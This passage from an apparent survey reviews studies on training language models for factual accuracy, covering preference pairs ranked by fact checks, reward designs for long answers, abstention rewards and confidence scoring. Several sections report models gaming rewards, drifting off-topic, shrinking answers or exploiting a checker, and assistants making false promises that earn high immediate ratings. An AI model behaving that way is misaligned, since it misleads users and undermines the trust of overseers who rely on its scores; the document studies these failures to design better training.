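*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, kept DPO but changed how the preferred answer was chosen. A model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and a smaller model checked the claims against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share of supported claims became the preferred answer. This required no human labelling, which would have been slow, since professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes per biography.

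With Llama 2 7B, the average biography contained 17.1 true claims, up from 12.2 after imitation alone, and 2.0 false ones, down from 5.2. On medical questions, true claims rose from 11.8 to 12.5 and false ones fell from 6.8 to 3.5. Because true claims increased, shorter answers alone cannot explain the drop in false ones. However, in 31 of 40 comparisons using the older Llama 1, GPT-4 rated the tuned model's answers as less conversational, and some biographies gave events out of order.

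A second version used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. If 17 of the 20 answers were "the cello", the score was 0.85. A false claim that Ma plays the flute would produce the same question and score, so this method favours claims about subjects the model knows well more than claims that match its most common answer.

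Even so, the method cut Llama 1's false claims per biography from 12.2 to 2.9, while true claims fell from 13.8 to 10.6. The scores used no outside facts, so the model must already have had some information about which subjects it was unsure of. On medical questions, the same method slightly increased the number of both true and false claims.

More accurate preferred answers don't always produce a more accurate model. In a pilot experiment for *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the researchers let Llama 2 7B look up documents before writing some biographies. These averaged 18.6 true and 15.9 false claims, better than the model managed from memory. They then trained the model, without access to documents, on different sets of biographies:

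| Training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Imitating biographies written from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on biographies from memory, ranked by a fact check | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to those from memory | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The model in the last row was trained with the most accurate preferred answers and produced by far the most false claims. Rewarding accurate answers can therefore still teach a model to make things up. The result fits Schulman and Goldberg's argument that copying a better-informed source teaches a model to state things it doesn't know. The model may have learned to include as many specific details as the documents did without learning those details.

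Lin, Gao and colleagues therefore changed both stages of training for the larger Llama 2 70B. They had a model identify the instructions that needed factual answers. For those instructions, they replaced the human-written example answers with the model's own, and added DPO pairs ranked by a fact check to the usual pairs ranked for helpfulness.

| Llama 2 70B | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Preferred to standard training |
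|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Standard training: instruction tuning, then helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Instruction tuning, then factual pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Both stages changed | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Ranking for helpfulness had added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones. The model itself did the ranking, so the result shows how a preference for detailed answers can affect accuracy, but not what human raters want. With both stages changed, the model made slightly more true claims and 6.5 fewer false ones than under standard training, and a GPT-4 judge found it about as helpful. It still made more false claims than after ordinary instruction tuning alone. Training only on factual pairs removed more errors but made the model clearly less helpful.

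Ranking whole answers also fails to separate true sentences from false ones. If a preferred biography has nine true sentences and one false one, DPO reinforces all ten. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the true sentences in preferred answers and the false sentences in rejected ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) keeps ordinary preference pairs but uses a true-or-false label on each answer to correct pairs in which the less accurate answer was preferred.

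### Rewarding long answers for accuracy

Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model writes them, which gives the model more chances to find a shortcut. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this in early trials. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney, offered more information on immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about that instead. To discourage such answers, they used a reward with three parts:

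R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web searches support. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the starting model's and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. Adding 1 to T penalizes very short answers. An answer with a single supported claim earns 0.5 for accuracy, while an answer with 20 claims, all supported, earns 0.95.

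The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering, using different combinations of the three parts. These are averages over six tests:

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
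| All three, with a large weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail gave excellent counts of supported and unsupported claims, but GPT-4o, which made the comparisons in the last column, preferred those answers least often because many of their true statements had little to do with the question. These counts can therefore mislead if nobody checks relevance. Rewarding accuracy and relevance added 5.5 supported claims and removed 11.3 unsupported ones without making the answers less helpful. DPO with the same fact checker reached almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

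In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with web pages collected beforehand and gives the answer 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. One error therefore reduces the reward to 0. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims gets an average reward of 0.35 and one with 20 claims gets 0.12, so leaving out doubtful claims raises the expected reward.

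They compared this reward with two others, using the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, and the same algorithm:

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score for general helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction found | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

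This comparison is good evidence that the choice of reward affects accuracy. Rewarding overall quality slightly increased false claims in long answers, while both factual rewards cut them by about a third or more. The quality judge's scores depended little on accuracy. In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

Training that rewarded answers without contradictions shortened the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). More than a third of the remaining claims were still incorrect.

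For short questions, "I don't know" earned the same reward as a right answer, so a model could earn the full reward by always abstaining. The penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages this. In the exact solution from the first section, training multiplies the probabilities of right answers and abstentions by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If a model starts with 20% right answers, 70% wrong answers and 10% abstentions on a question, strong training removes the wrong answers and leaves about 67% right answers and 33% abstentions. If the starting model never gives the right answer, only abstentions remain.

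Real training came fairly close to this ideal on PopQA. Out of every 100 questions, right answers fell from about 20 to 18 and wrong ones from 71 to 27, while the model declined to answer 55. When the researchers made it guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts. But in one test with a weaker penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. The researchers stopped training if any general test score fell by more than 10%, which probably helped preserve the model's other abilities.

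*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines several signals to prevent shortcuts. It checks answers against a prepared list of facts, adds a score from a preference reward model and deducts points for excessive length.

### Separating abstentions from errors

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the experiment proposed in the theory section, in which two copies of a model learn from the same answer key but only one has a reason to abstain. Both copies got +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one copy got −1 for an abstention and the other got 0.

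In the earlier group of eight answers, with one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know", the average under the three-way reward is −0.625. The abstention is 0.625 above average and each wrong guess is 0.375 below, so training favours abstaining. The two-way reward would give the abstention the same score as a wrong guess.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over four tests, were:

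| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory: before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory: two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory: three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents: before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents: two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents: three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

From memory, the two-way reward produced the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found in commercial models, with more right answers, more wrong ones and almost no abstentions. Because both copies had the same answer key, mistaken judges can't explain the difference. The result strongly supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that grading without credit for abstention encourages guessing.

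When given documents, the model trained with the three-way reward gave 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the one trained with the two-way reward, but also 8 fewer right ones. Compared with the untrained model, it gave more right answers with documents and slightly fewer without them. Qwen2.5-7B had a larger drop without documents, from 22.7% right to 18.6%.

The reward for abstaining sets how sure a model should be before it answers. With a reward of 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a reward of 0.5, the chance must be above 75%. On one test, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues prefer 0 because they score a model by subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right. If wrong answers counted double, 0.5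 would be slightly better.

Teaching a model to abstain by example can make it decline questions on other subjects that it could have answered. For comparison, the researchers collected the questions that a model had got wrong in all 256 attempts and trained it to answer "I don't know" to them. That model declined 91.3% of GSM8K's school maths problems and solved only 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than it had solved before training.

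### Scoring stated confidence

A model could instead answer every question and say how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, to the usual reward for correctness:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose a model answers "Mount Kenya" and states a confidence of 70%. If the answer matches the answer key, the reward is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If it does not, the reward is 0 − 0.7² = −0.49.

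Now suppose the model gets such questions right 70% of the time. Its average reward is 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. Claiming 100% confidence would earn 0.40 on average, and claiming 50% would earn 0.45. For any probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

which is highest when q equals p. It then equals p², so a model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

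The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with and without the confidence term:

| | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE | Six other tests: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 |

The confidence term almost eliminated miscalibration on the training task and roughly halved it on other tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy. The calibration error on those other tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Its outputs on HotpotQA were also longer, at 249 tokens compared with 92, mainly because it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, they averaged 113 tokens and ECE was 0.09.

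This method doesn't remove wrong answers, and on HotpotQA there were slightly more of them. Its benefit depends on a user or program acting on the stated confidence, for instance by checking any answer with confidence below 80%.

### Rewarding agreement with sources

When a model has documents to work from, a reward can also check whether they support its reasoning. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to diagnose heart disease from hospital records and to answer bar exam questions. A separate model compares the reasoning with one source at a time and estimates

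g = P(source supports the reasoning) − P(source contradicts it)

The value of g furthest from zero counts, whether positive or negative. The total reward is 1 for the required format, up to 1 for correctness, and g + 1 for agreement. The total can therefore be higher for a well-supported wrong answer than for an unsupported correct one. For example, a wrong bar exam answer with g = 0.9 earns 2.9, while a right one with g = −0.5 earns 2.5.

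An experiment with Llama 3.2 3B on the medical task separates the effects:

| Reward | Score for the top three diagnoses | Average agreement with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Correctness | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Correctness and agreement | 54.5 | 77.0 |

The correctness reward produced all of the gain in diagnostic accuracy. Rewarding agreement made the reasoning much easier to verify but lowered accuracy by 3 points. With both rewards, the share of diagnoses that were right and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and the share that were wrong and contradicted fell from 11.6% to 2.4%.

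Those last figures come from the checker used in training. When the researchers switched to an independent one, the share of wrong and contradicted diagnoses fell by only 0.3 to 1.8 points across five models. They suggest that the second checker was less sensitive because it had no biomedical training, but the models may also have learned to score well on the first checker specifically. A model can also get a full score for agreement by repeating an error in its source.

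### Waiting for the outcome

The shop experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest changing when people give feedback. Suppose a customer gives 1 point to an assistant that promises a feature and 0 to one that admits the product lacks it, but changes the 1 to −1 after buying the product. The false promise earns one point more than the honest answer if feedback is collected immediately, but one point less if it is collected after the purchase.

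In *RLHS*, users fared better when evaluators saw a simulated outcome before giving their ratings. Such training may reduce satisfaction during the conversation, since an honest assistant has to disappoint some customers. A developer who measured only immediate ratings could therefore mistake the improvement for a decline. The method also depends on the simulation, because a false promise keeps its high rating if the simulated customer never notices that the promised feature is missing.

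### How reliable the checkers are

Automatic fact checkers decide both the rewards and most of the results in these studies, so a model could improve its scores by exploiting a checker's mistakes. Tian and colleagues tested for this by hiring people to check some of the answers from Llama 1:

| | Human checkers: before → after | Automatic checker: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58.2% → 84.6% correct | 66.9% → 92.1% correct |
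| Medical questions | 66.2% → 83.8% correct | 53.4% → 80.6% correct |

The human checkers confirmed both gains. For biographies, the human and automatic checks found gains of about the same size, but for medical questions the automatic checker measured a gain of 27 points and the human checkers only 18. An automatic checker that works well on one subject may therefore overstate progress on another.

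Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had no human checks because they estimated the cost at about $4 per answer. They used different models for training and evaluation but the same procedure of extracting claims and searching the web, so both could miss the same errors. The contradiction check used by Chen, Asai and colleagues can pass an invented detail that none of the retrieved pages mentions. However, their evaluation of long answers required support for each claim, and the improvement there suggests that the model didn't rely much on such details to pass the check.

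Short questions with reference answers are easier to mark. Three judges put the *TruthRL* model's error rate between 18.2% and 20.2% on one test, whereas Sun's judges differed by almost 22 points on TruthfulQA. The figures for helpfulness are less certain because they also come from language models, which can favour a particular length or style, so some of the apparent losses may only reflect the judges' preferences.
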